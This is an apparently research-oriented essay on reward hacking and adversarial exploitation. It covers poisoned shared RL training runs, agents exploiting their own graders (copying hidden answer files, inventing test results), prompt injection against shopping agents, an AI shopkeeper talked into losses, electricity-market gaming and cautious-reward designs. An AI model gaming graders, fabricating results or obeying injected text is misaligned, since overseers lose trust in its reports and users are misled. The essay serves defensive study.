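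Li, Wu and Liu also tested whether a repaired judge protects a training run. They trained a small model on mathematics problems ten times with an ordinary Qwen3-30B judge and ten times with one retrained on the strings they had found. Five of the runs with the ordinary judge collapsed into producing answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and most of those answers were blank. None of the runs with the retrained judge collapsed, and the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42 out of 8,000. A new search found no string that worked against the retrained judge.

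Another checker shows the limits of testing with a fixed list. It had accepted new strings on less than 4 percent of questions, so it looked like the safest in the study, but all five training runs that used it collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, this checker generated an answer and approved it.

### Judges in 2026

The strongest judges of spring 2026 are much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o. Some newer models still favour answers based on their position. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the answer in one position about 59 percent of the time, although each answer had appeared equally often in both positions.

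Evidence about attacks has not kept up with newer models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 25 to 46 percent of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both long superseded. Li, Wu and Liu left proprietary judges out of their study, and Norman and colleagues did not attack the proprietary judges in theirs. A judge's higher accuracy on sincere answers is weak evidence that it resists attacks, as Qwen2.5-72B's results show.

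*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that committees of judges helped against attacks, which succeeded 39 percent of the time against three models voting together and 19 percent against seven. Zhao's five votes were less dependable, possibly because they all came from one model and shared its blind spots.

### Unwanted content in shared training runs

A reward can also be exploited when it is completely accurate. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied training runs in which several parties pool their examples. Each party uses its own copy of a model to answer questions and sends the answers to the others. Everyone then trains on the whole pool. Sending text takes little bandwidth, so the parties can work over ordinary connections instead of in one data centre.

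The training method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). A model learns from a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i has an *advantage*:

advantage of i = (reward of i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward in the mathematics task was 1 if the correct final answer appeared between the required tags, and 0 otherwise.

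Suppose an adversary wrote three of the 12 answers in a group. All three are correct, and so are three of the other nine. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every correct answer has an advantage of 1. If the adversary put an irrelevant phrase in its reasoning, training reinforces the phrase as strongly as the calculation. The effect weakens as the honest models improve. Once they get eight of their nine answers right, a correct answer's advantage is only 0.3.

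This reward accurately measures whether the final answer is correct and in the right place, and the adversary's answers meet both conditions. Checking the final answer more carefully would not help, because the reward doesn't cover the rest of the answer. Whoever writes such a rule can see that it leaves out the reasoning. That omission does little harm while a model learns only from its own answers, because the model would hardly ever write an arbitrary phrase by chance. Pooling answers lets an adversary put the phrase in the answers the model learns from.

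Blagoev and colleagues ran each attack five times with four copies of a small Qwen model, one of which the adversary controlled. The table shows what the three honest models learned within 100 rounds of training, and how well two defences worked.

| What the adversary added | Result without a defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
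| A wrong result for sums and products of two and two | About 90% success | Failed | Models learned the error, then unlearned it after about 50 rounds |
| Code that loads the adversary's own software library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length | Failed | Failed |

In the arithmetic attack, the adversary's solutions contained the wrong sum but ended with the correct answer, so they earned the full reward. The honest models copied the wrong sum into their own work and then got related questions wrong. The software library could be even more dangerous, because the adversary could leave it harmless during training and change it after the model's release.

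Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks with the correct answers hidden from participants, and the attacks still worked. The adversary generated several solutions and took the most common result as the answer. It had more power when each party chose its own questions, because it wrote every answer in a group. It could make half of them nonsense, which lowers the average reward and so raises the advantage of the rest.

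### Checking what participants send

A KL penalty gave minimal protection against the phrase and slowed useful learning.

In the token check in the table, each party rejects an answer it receives if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point according to its own model. The check catches arbitrary phrases, but a wrong digit can pass because a small model gives some probability to many digits. Long answers pass because the adversary generated them with the same model. The check also requires every party to have an identical model.

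For the other defence, a Qwen2.5-14B judge read each answer, and any answer it rejected received zero reward. The judge assesses the whole answer, including parts the reward does not measure, but it makes errors of its own. The table shows what the judge accepted in a separate test.

| Answers | Accepted when the judge reasoned first | Accepted when it gave only a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With the irrelevant phrase | 3.75% | 86% |
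| With the wrong arithmetic | 1.54% | 19.44% |
| Honest and correct | 74.75% | 95% |

When the judge reasoned before grading, it caught far more attacks but rejected a quarter of the good answers. A larger judge, Qwen2.5-32B, accepted 96 percent of the good answers but also 37 percent of the answers containing the phrase, apparently because it focused on the mathematics.

None of the adversaries knew about the defences. An adversary who did could add text designed to fool the judge, as Zheng and colleagues did on leaderboards. Blagoev and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They knew of no shared training run of this kind that paid its participants, which may have limited the incentive to attack one.

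### Agents that exploit their own graders

In a shared run, the honest models are victims of another participant, but an AI agent can also exploit its own grader with no outsider involved. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from 2024 and 2025 did this. The agents could run programs and edit files, and their tasks included cleaning data and speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution, but shortcuts were available too. For example, OpenAI's o3 once found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. In another case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible test results for a model it had never trained.

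Thaman mainly compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases, compared with 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned by reinforcement learning alone. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed a similar pattern. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, though the comparison does not isolate its effect because the two models' later training differed in more than one respect.

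A designer has more control here than in a shared run because they own the environment the agent works in. Thaman hid the grader's files, protected the scoring programs, checked intermediate steps and tightened the rules for valid output. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after).

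The rate of shortcuts rose again when Thaman made the honest work in the original environment longer and harder but left the shortcuts unchanged. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had taken no shortcuts on the standard tasks, took them in 1.8 percent of cases. Claude's increase, taken alone, could be due to chance, but none of the 13 models' rates fell.

Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits. The 0.8 percent figure comes from models that had never trained in the hardened environment. Training there would reward any remaining shortcut, much as Li, Wu and Liu's training runs exposed a flaw in the checker that had looked safest.

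## Market software and AI shopkeepers

In markets, the adversaries are traders and customers, who profit when the software they deal with makes a mistake. The best-documented case involves no learned AI. Starting in September 2010, JPMorgan placed bids in California's electricity market that looked likely to lose money, and the market's software responded by paying the bank far more than the market price. In 2025, customers of a small shop run by Anthropic's AI model Claude cost the shop money, mostly by asking for lower prices.

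### Compensating power plants for their costs

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the state's wholesale electricity market. Each plant submits a price for running at its lowest stable output, called *minimum load*, and further prices for any energy above that. A day ahead, CAISO's software picks the cheapest combination of bids that meets expected demand. On the day itself, a real-time market adjusts the schedules, and a plant can buy back energy it sold the day before instead of producing it.

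Only the bids for energy above minimum load set the market price, so a plant can follow CAISO's instructions and still fail to cover the fixed cost of starting up and running. CAISO therefore makes up any shortfall with *bid cost recovery*:

payment = the plant's bid costs − its market revenue

The bid costs are the prices the plant submitted, which may differ from what it spends. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains that without this payment, plants would probably add their fixed costs to their energy bids and distort the market price.

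In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates these markets, ruled that plants should not receive bid cost recovery for energy they never delivered. CAISO therefore multiplied both costs and revenue by a delivery factor. In simplified form, this was

delivery factor = (energy produced − minimum load) / (energy scheduled the day before − minimum load)

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011) gives an example in which the software schedules a plant with a minimum load of 100 megawatts to produce 400. If the plant produces only 100, the factor is zero, and the formula counts none of its market revenue, including what it earned on the 100 megawatts it did produce.

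### How money-losing bids became profitable

JPMorgan controlled several old gas-fired plants in southern California that usually cost more to run than the market price, which averaged $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. Two units at Huntington Beach seldom ran in the first eight months of 2010, and the bank lost money on them. Its staff then changed the bids. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the method, using facts that JPMorgan admitted:

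1. For minimum load, the bank registered the highest price the rules allowed, twice the estimated cost. For one unit this was about $8,200 an hour for 91 megawatts, or $90 per megawatt-hour.
2. For energy above that, up to about 225 megawatts, it bid −$30 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price allowed. In effect, it offered to pay CAISO to take the energy.
3. At those prices, running at full output works out at about $19 per megawatt-hour. This was below the market price, so the software scheduled the unit. The bank still received the market price for all the energy it sold, because the market pays that price even to plants that bid less.
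4. On the day, the bank offered to buy back the energy above minimum load at about 120 percent of the previous day's price. This was usually slightly more than the real-time price, so the software often accepted and cut the unit to minimum load.
5. The delivery factor fell to zero. The formula then largely ignored the negative bids, which would have reduced the payment, and also ignored the market revenue. CAISO paid the full minimum-load price on top of what the bank had already earned for the same energy.

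The table shows the result for one unit on September 22, 2010.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Energy sold the day before | $143,930 |
| Energy bought back on the day | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Loss at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Bid cost recovery | $159,987 |
| Profit before fixed costs such as rent | $125,382 |

Over about six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices but received $34.6 million in bid cost recovery. In October 2010, the bank's staff circulated an optimistic estimate that similar bids could earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018, after rent and operating costs.

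The bank could find this weakness without a private copy of the software, because CAISO published the formula in a manual on its website and told the bank each day which bids it had accepted and at what price. FERC concluded that the bank could usually predict the software's decisions after watching how the software responded to test bids.

### Whether CAISO knew

CAISO had chosen to count only revenue from delivered energy. Before it opened the market in April 2009, its tests and simulations had shown that counting revenue from all scheduled energy would underpay some plants. This rule made the formula more accurate in the cases CAISO had simulated, but less accurate when a plant arranged for the software to cut its output.

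There is no sign that CAISO had considered such a plant. CAISO's *Petition for Limited Waiver of Tariff Provisions* (2011) describes part of the problem as a good-faith error that became apparent only when the bidding practice became prominent. Under the test for knowingly accepting an error, this gap counts as one the designers never knew about. CAISO gave that account after the exploit, when it had reason to want to look blameless, but it asked FERC to approve a repair in the same month that it found the cause.

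The overpayments also give a rare measure of how much an adversary can increase the cost of an existing error. Since the market opened, CAISO had broken its own rules by leaving out revenue from minimum-load energy when it calculated payments. CAISO's *Motion to File Answer One Day Out of Time* (2011) puts the cost at about $1.1 million a month until July 2010. The error affected the accounts of 32 of the 83 firms that submitted bids, roughly in proportion to the energy each scheduled. From August 2010 to February 2011, during the new bidding, it cost about $4.6 million a month, around four times as much.

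The bidding practice cost more than that in total, because CAISO's rules also required it to leave out revenue from energy that plants sold but did not deliver. CAISO attributed about $57 million of bid cost recovery payments in those seven months to the practice, 43 percent of the total.

### Repairs and new strategies

In January 2011, CAISO noticed that bid cost recovery had reached $16 million in December, up from a previous range of $5 million to $11 million a month. Its first fix took effect on March 26. The new formula counted the revenue from all the energy a plant had been scheduled to sell above minimum load, even if the plant ran below its schedule. It also counted minimum-load revenue whenever the plant ran at minimum load.

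CAISO kept the change narrow so that other plants could keep bidding flexibly. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011) reports that the practice stopped for only about ten days. Starting April 1, some of the same plants returned with modified bids.

The software planned each day separately, and one new strategy exploited this. The bank bid −$30 for the last hours of one day, so the software scheduled its plants at high output. It then bid $999 for the first two hours of the next day. The plants could not slow down immediately, so the software had to schedule them for those hours too, and CAISO paid $999 per megawatt-hour when the market price was about $12. Between April 1 and June 18, the bank received about $26 million in bid cost recovery.

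In another strategy, the bank charged $1 for a standby service that a plant can provide only when running well above minimum load. It then offered energy at $999 in the real-time market, so the software cut its plants to minimum load. CAISO's staff had to order them back up by hand, at the $999 price.

FERC counted 12 bidding strategies that the bank used in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. The bank began ten of them while FERC was already investigating, and its bidding prompted five requests for rule changes. As with KataGo's rings, blocking one strategy did not remove the general weakness.

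Unlike KataGo's developer, FERC could punish the adversary. In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to benefit California's electricity customers. The bank neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. CAISO also recalculated past payments to all plants. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), this was expected to return $52 million.

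### A redesign that expected adversaries

For its next major redesign, CAISO proposed calculating bid cost recovery separately for the day-ahead and real-time markets, as described in FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2013). CAISO expected this to encourage useful real-time bids, but it also expected some plants to try to inflate their payments by not following instructions.

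CAISO therefore proposed to compare each plant's instructed output with its actual output every ten minutes. An interval would count against a plant if its output deviated by more than 10 percent in a direction that raised its payment. If this happened in at least four of the last 12 intervals, CAISO would calculate the plant's costs from the market price instead of the plant's bid. In a sample of past data, 97.5 percent of plant-hours stayed below that threshold, so the safeguard would rarely affect ordinary operation.

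CAISO also proposed a clause that would let it recover overpayments if someone exploited the delivery factor in an unforeseen way. It removed the clause after FERC's order, according to CAISO's *Compliance Filing* (2014). The redesign took effect in May 2014. Troutman Energy Report notes that FERC had meanwhile approved lowering the cap on plants' registered minimum-load prices from 200 to 150 percent of estimated cost.

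CAISO had also extended the payment rule to batteries, although they lack many of the start-up costs and operating limits that justified it for conventional plants. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2025) reports that batteries received about $58 million in bid cost recovery between January 2022 and September 2024. Their share of these payments was much higher than their share of the energy supplied. This time CAISO identified the gap before it had shown that anyone was exploiting it systematically. It warned that traders might use strategic bids to inflate the payments further, and asked to change the formula.

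### Exploiting an objective or supplying false facts

An adversary can exploit a system's flawed objective or lie to the system. We can tell which happened by asking whether the system would have done what its designer wanted if everything the adversary told it had been true. If so, the adversary succeeded by deception; otherwise, the objective was at fault. Manheim similarly distinguishes adversarial optimization from input spoofing in his failure modes.

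The original California strategy exploited the objective by getting CAISO's formula to overpay without giving it any false information. A bid of −$30 is an offer, not a statement of fact, and the bank had to honour it if the software accepted. The minimum-load price was twice the estimated cost, but the rules allowed that.

In Michigan, the bank did supply a false fact. On October 30, 2010, it learned that the Midwest market's software had scheduled one of its plants for the last four hours of October 31. It then changed the plant's stated minimum running time for November 1 from four hours to 20, and raised most of that day's energy prices to $1,000. The bank's own compliance staff had written that a 20-hour minimum was inconsistent with the plant's design. The software would have kept the plant running for another 16 hours, and the bank would have received about $2.5 million for burning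 $123,000 worth of gas, but a market operator intervened. The strategy also relied on the same weakness as the midnight bids, because the software committed to one day's schedule before it received the next day's bids.

The distinction does not settle what is legal. FERC regarded even the permitted bids as fraudulent, because they "falsely appeared economic" to the software and the bank intended them to trigger payments outside the market. It argued that conduct can deceive without any false statement, and that no list of banned acts could be complete. A broad rule against manipulation filled gaps in the market's rules, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say courts do for incomplete contracts, but FERC could use it only to recover money after the software had made its mistakes.

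The two problems also need different repairs. An operator can check a plant's stated running time against its equipment, but stopping the permitted bids meant changing the formula. Both problems arose with batteries too. While CAISO was asking to change the formula, FERC approved fines against Sonoran West Solar Holdings for misstating how much charge its batteries would hold at the start of the day (Burnett, 2024, *FERC Approves Fines on Batteries for Misleading Bids in CAISO*). On the dates in question, the stated charge at two batteries was on average more than 400 megawatt-hours above the measured charge.

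### Claude's shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers on Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions, which told it to make profits by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

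Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, and they soon found that they could talk the AI shopkeeper into giving them discount codes and even some free goods. They also goaded it into taking a substantial loss on tungsten cubes, a novelty that became popular in the office. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* suggests that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If this is right, the written objective was accurate, but training had also given Claude the objective of pleasing the person it was talking to, which often prevailed. The two objectives rarely conflict when someone wants help with an essay, but they conflict constantly in a shop because customers want to pay less.

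These losses came mainly from a flawed objective, since asking for a discount is not deception. A customer who falsely claimed that a manager had approved a lower price would have been using deception. Some of the losses involved no adversary, because Claude also quoted prices for metal cubes without first checking what they cost.

Anthropic ran the shop to find out how such a system would fail, but there is no sign that it had foreseen this weakness. It then made changes and continued the experiment, knowingly leaving the weakness partly open. This was reasonable because the stakes were low.

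Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop had newer models, better tools and another AI acting as chief executive. The shop also had to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after the chief executive was added, but it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused, and refunds and store credits rose. The chief executive was also a Claude model, so it probably shared the shopkeeper's tendency to please customers. The procedures were a more promising fix because they did not rely on either model to refuse customers.

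### Sellers that target AI shoppers

Microsoft researchers studied the opposite arrangement, in which AI agents do the shopping and sellers try to influence them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for what they choose. The initial experiments used 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customers and businesses were synthetic, so the researchers knew what each customer wanted and could measure how well its agent had chosen.

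In one set of experiments, some businesses tried to manipulate the agents by inventing awards, claiming large numbers of satisfied customers, or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a message that the agent may treat as an instruction from its user.

| Customer's agent | Invented awards and popularity | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
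| Claude Sonnet 4 | No effect | No effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generally resisted | Affected by the strongest version |
| GPT-4o | Generally resisted | All payments went to the manipulative business |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Increased payments to it | All payments went to it |
| Qwen3-4B | Increased payments to it | All payments went to it |

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table, so it is better evidence that models differ than of how well current shopping agents resist adversaries.

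Invented awards and food-poisoning scares are false facts. If they were true, an agent would be right to change its choice because of them. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly as either a false fact or an exploit of an error in the agent's objective, because it tries to replace the objective. It resembles the forged instructions that let a program giving the same answer to every prompt top the chatbot leaderboards.

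Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, so answering quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering better quality. A seller could exploit this without manipulating the agent, by sending an entirely truthful offer faster. This is the closest parallel to the California bids, because the fault was in how the agent chose, not in the information it had.

Microsoft's deliberate search for these weaknesses does not show what the models' developers knew at release. Developers knew about prompt injection in general well before 2025, but there is no comparable sign that any of them had considered a preference for first offers and decided to leave it unfixed. An agent could avoid that weakness by waiting for several offers before comparing them, but it would still have to check a restaurant's awards with whoever gave them.

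## A robot that trusts its objective only where it was tested

Most of the repairs so far closed gaps that someone had already exploited. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to handle gaps that its designer has not yet found.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps with dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward that works well there. Her maps contain no lava, so she does not think to penalise it. When the robot meets lava, its terrain detector gives a meaningless reading, the reward takes an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

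Alice did not foresee lava, but she knows which maps she used in her tests, and inverse reward design gives the robot that information too. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, but as good evidence only for the kinds of terrain on those maps. This partly substitutes for the unwritten terms that fill gaps in human contracts.

### Working back from the written reward

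The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like on the maps she tested. The robot considers many *candidate rewards*, each a possible version of what she really wants. If a candidate is correct, the chance that Alice would write the reward she wrote is

chance = exp(β × V) / Z

V is how much the candidate values the behaviour the written reward produces on the test maps. β is Alice's skill at writing rewards, and at zero she writes them at random. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward she might have written, which makes the chances add up to 1. The robot multiplies each candidate's chance by how plausible the candidate was beforehand, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

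Suppose Alice could write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across grass, and she writes the first. The robot considers two candidates. In one, lava is harmless, and in the other it is ruinous. Both value the dirt route at 3 and the grass route at 1, because neither route touches lava. With β = 1, both give the same chance that Alice would write what she wrote:

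e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her choice. If it began by giving the candidates equal probability, it still does. But under a candidate that scores grass higher, with the routes worth 1 and 3, the chance of her making that choice is only 0.12, so that candidate becomes about seven times less likely relative to each of the others. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass but still unsure about lava.

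Calculating Z exactly is usually impossible, because it requires predicting the robot's behaviour under every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible rewards. The other treats the written reward as if Alice had demonstrated good behaviour on the test maps, and a higher β counts as more demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst candidate

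Uncertainty about lava makes no difference if the robot averages over the candidate objectives. Suppose a route across lava is worth 9 if lava is harmless and −3 if it is ruinous, while a detour along dirt is worth 2 either way. The lava route averages 3, so the robot takes it. A cautious robot instead compares the worst cases, −3 and 2, and takes the detour.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding 100 to the value of every route under one candidate objective could change which candidate looks worst, even though the routes would still rank the same under that candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered setting the value of the starting position to zero under every candidate, which tends to keep the robot where it is when the candidates differ widely. They also tried using the average features of the tested behaviour as the reference point, which makes the robot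 look for a route similar to those it took in the tests. This worked best in their initial comparison, probably because the new maps usually still had such a route.

*Inverse Reward Design* tests a cautious robot in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, target and lava squares. The test maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the new maps had 5 percent lava. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square on the test maps, but on the new maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava, whereas the cautious robot went to a target where both sensors' readings matched.

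In a harder version, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. When Alice fitted her reward directly to those numbers, the cautious robot still entered lava much less often than the literal one. Both did worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference, because it had to find simple rewards that matched behaviour planned on the sorted squares and work out how uncertain those rewards were.

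Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it avoids a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that letting the robot ask its designer further questions will be essential.

### Two ways to attack a cautious robot

Lavaland contains no adversary. The two attacks described here follow from how the method works, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test either.

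An adversary could look for situations that seem familiar but the robot misjudges. The robot is cautious only where its candidate objectives disagree, and they disagree only about what the tests didn't settle. Suppose dirt is safe and slopes are safe, but dirt on a steep slope gives way. The candidates in the paper score each feature separately and add up the results, so none of them can represent a danger that comes from combining features. If Alice tested dirt and slopes separately, every candidate rates the dirt slope as safe, and so does the robot's worst-case estimate. An adversary that finds the slope can lead the robot there at any time. KataGo had a similar weakness, because its network wrongly rated ordinary stones as safe when they were arranged in a ring.

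Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method works well only if the candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Adding more complicated candidates would help with the slope but create more disagreement in harmless situations, so the robot would stop more often.

An adversary who only wants the robot to fail can trigger its caution on purpose, for example by laying a harmless red mat across every path. Alice never tested mats, so some candidate objectives treat them like lava. If the robot uses its starting position as the reference point, it may not move at all. If the robot asks Alice for help, the adversary can use up her time by changing the colour of the mats each day. She may eventually start approving mats without looking, and then the adversary can put one over a hole.

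An adversary needs much less skill to make a robot cautious than to find an error. If the simulated runner studied by Gleave and colleagues had stopped whenever its internal activity looked unusual, even the opponent that moved at random would probably have won most of its games.

How much this matters depends on what happens when the robot stops. A delivery robot that waits for an answer loses some time, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. The designer can limit the damage by making the robot remember answers, so that each kind of mat works only once, much as Libratus added its opponents' bet sizes overnight. This helps if inventing a new kind of mat takes the adversary more effort than answering a question takes Alice.

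### Choosing at random among good options

Another way to handle a faulty objective is to optimise it less. In 2015 MIRI announced a paper by Jessica Taylor on *quantilizers*, agents that do this by choosing their actions partly at random. Taylor's motivating example is an agent told to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a set of actions that are safe on average, such as those people usually take. It ranks them by the proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If the original actions cause an average hidden harm of k, the quantilizer's choices cause an average of at most k/q. When q is one tenth, for example, that limit is ten times k. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains that if hidden effects can only be harmful, no other strategy has a better guarantee. An agent that always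 takes its top-ranked action has no comparable guarantee, because all the harm could lie in that action.

This can work well against a system's own optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) discusses the CoastRunners boat, whose circling scored about 20 percent more than a winning strategy. A quantilizer would probably lose only about that much of its score by choosing from a wide range of winning routes.

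Manheim objects that limiting a system's own optimisation does not protect it from others who exploit it. Suppose a shopping agent receives 100 offers, and the one that looks best is a trap. An agent that takes the best-looking offer always falls for it, while one that picks at random from the top ten does so 10 percent of the time. But if a dishonest seller can supply ten of the 100 offers, all of the top ten may be traps, in which case the second agent always falls for one too.

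Choosing at random is useful because errors in the reward may be in the worst possible places. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* compares this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on randomly ordered lists but slow on some others. Shuffling a list before sorting it makes it much harder for anyone to supply a slow one. Likewise, random choice helps when the faulty rewards are in the places the system would otherwise head for, but it would achieve nothing if they were scattered by chance.

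The paper proves a limit on the damage. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share c of situations have faulty rewards. If enough situations offer a high reward and the agent can stay in whichever it chooses, a suitably tuned quantilizer loses, on average, at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

With faults in 0.1 percent of situations, that is about 0.06 per step, wherever the faults are. An ordinary agent could lose nearly 1.

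In a small experiment on a grid, one faulty square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and each goal square had a reward of 0.9. An ordinary learner spent almost all its time on the faulty square and received less than 0.04 in true reward. With four goal squares, quantilizers received between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on how they were tuned, but with only one they received between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because a quantilizer that happened to pick the faulty square stayed there.

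This reply works against an adversary who decides where the errors are but not how common they are. If one offer in 100 is a trap, k/q is 1 percent divided by 10 percent, so the agent falls for the trap at most 10 percent of the time. With ten traps in 100, the limit rises to 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Steering usually makes errors more common. The paper assumes in its proof that faults do not change over time, and leaves changing faults as an open question.

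Manheim is therefore right about an adversary with unlimited access, but a quantilizer can still help if something else limits the adversary's share of the options. For example, a marketplace could allow each seller one offer, though it would also have to stop sellers from registering under many names. The paper has a similar case in which an agent can end up in one of two situations, and many different actions lead to the faulty one. Agents that randomise over actions nearly always end up there, while a quantilizer that chooses between the two situations does so only half the time.

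Demski and Garrabrant raise two practical problems: where the trusted set of actions comes from, and how to choose the level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. An adversary makes both problems harder, because actions that are safe in ordinary situations may not be safe in one the adversary has arranged.

### Pessimistic rewards in 2025 and 2026

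Research on chatbots has since applied the idea behind Alice's cautious robot to reward models, by lowering scores that may be too high. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such methods are versions of one formula. If several reward models give an answer different scores r, the adjusted score is

−β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

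Here β controls how pessimistic the result is. If two models score an answer 1 and 5, the plain average is 3. The adjusted score is 2.8 when β is 10, 1.7 when β is 1 and 1.1 when β is 0.1. A very large β gives the average, and a very small one gives the lowest score, as in Alice's worst-case planning. But this kind of pessimism doesn't correct errors that the models share. If both wrongly give a bad answer 5, the adjusted score is 5 whatever β is.

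Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make a single reward model pessimistic. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

1. A chatbot writes up to 128 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks its favourite.
2. Training lowers the favourite's score relative to that of a standard answer.
3. Training also penalises the reward model for contradicting the original human comparisons, which stops it from marking everything down.

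Scores therefore stay high mainly where the human comparisons support them. Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts, using a small model with about a billion parameters. The table shows how often a language model judge chose the trained model's summary over a human-written one.

| Reward model used in training | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
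| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward model hardly improved on the ordinary one's best result, but it made the KL penalty unnecessary. Without the penalty, the policy moved far from the starting model and still wrote good summaries. When the chatbot instead wrote 64 summaries and the reward model picked one, PET raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 percent.

Training without a KL penalty is a fairly demanding test, because the policy can search for errors anywhere. But the experiments included no other search of that kind, and no outsider tried to fool the finished reward model. PET was trained on answers that a chatbot would write, so its training would not have included the kind of nonsense that Zhang and colleagues found. The method's mathematical guarantee compares the result only with policies whose answers the human comparisons cover, which leaves out the neglected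 region.

Other methods estimate how uncertain each score is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score a range and uses it to keep a chatbot from chasing high but doubtful scores. It sets the ranges by *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on known examples to choose ranges wide enough to contain the true value a stated share of the time. This guarantee normally depends on new answers resembling the known examples, and an adversary has good reason to seek answers that don't. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for answers that are outliers in the reward model's internal activity. An adversary could look for misjudged answers that are not outliers.

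Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two signs of uncertainty. One is disagreement among five value estimates, and the other is disagreement among three simulated human judges. The agent then scores each action as

score = average value estimate / (1 + weighted uncertainty)

In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, three trap squares gave a reward even though the designer did not want the agent to visit them. An ordinary learner visited them about 4,290 times in its last 100 runs, while the cautious agent visited them 274 times, 93.6 percent fewer. Three established methods for cautious learning did not reduce the visits.

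The cautious agent's average reward was only 1.23 per run, compared with about 166 for the ordinary learner. Singha explains that this is intentional, because the agent gives up the traps' rewards. But if each trap was worth 4 points, as in the standard setting, the visits it still made to traps would alone have earned it about 11 points per run. Its much lower total suggests that it seldom collected the 10 points for reaching the real goal, and that it may have avoided the traps partly by achieving little.

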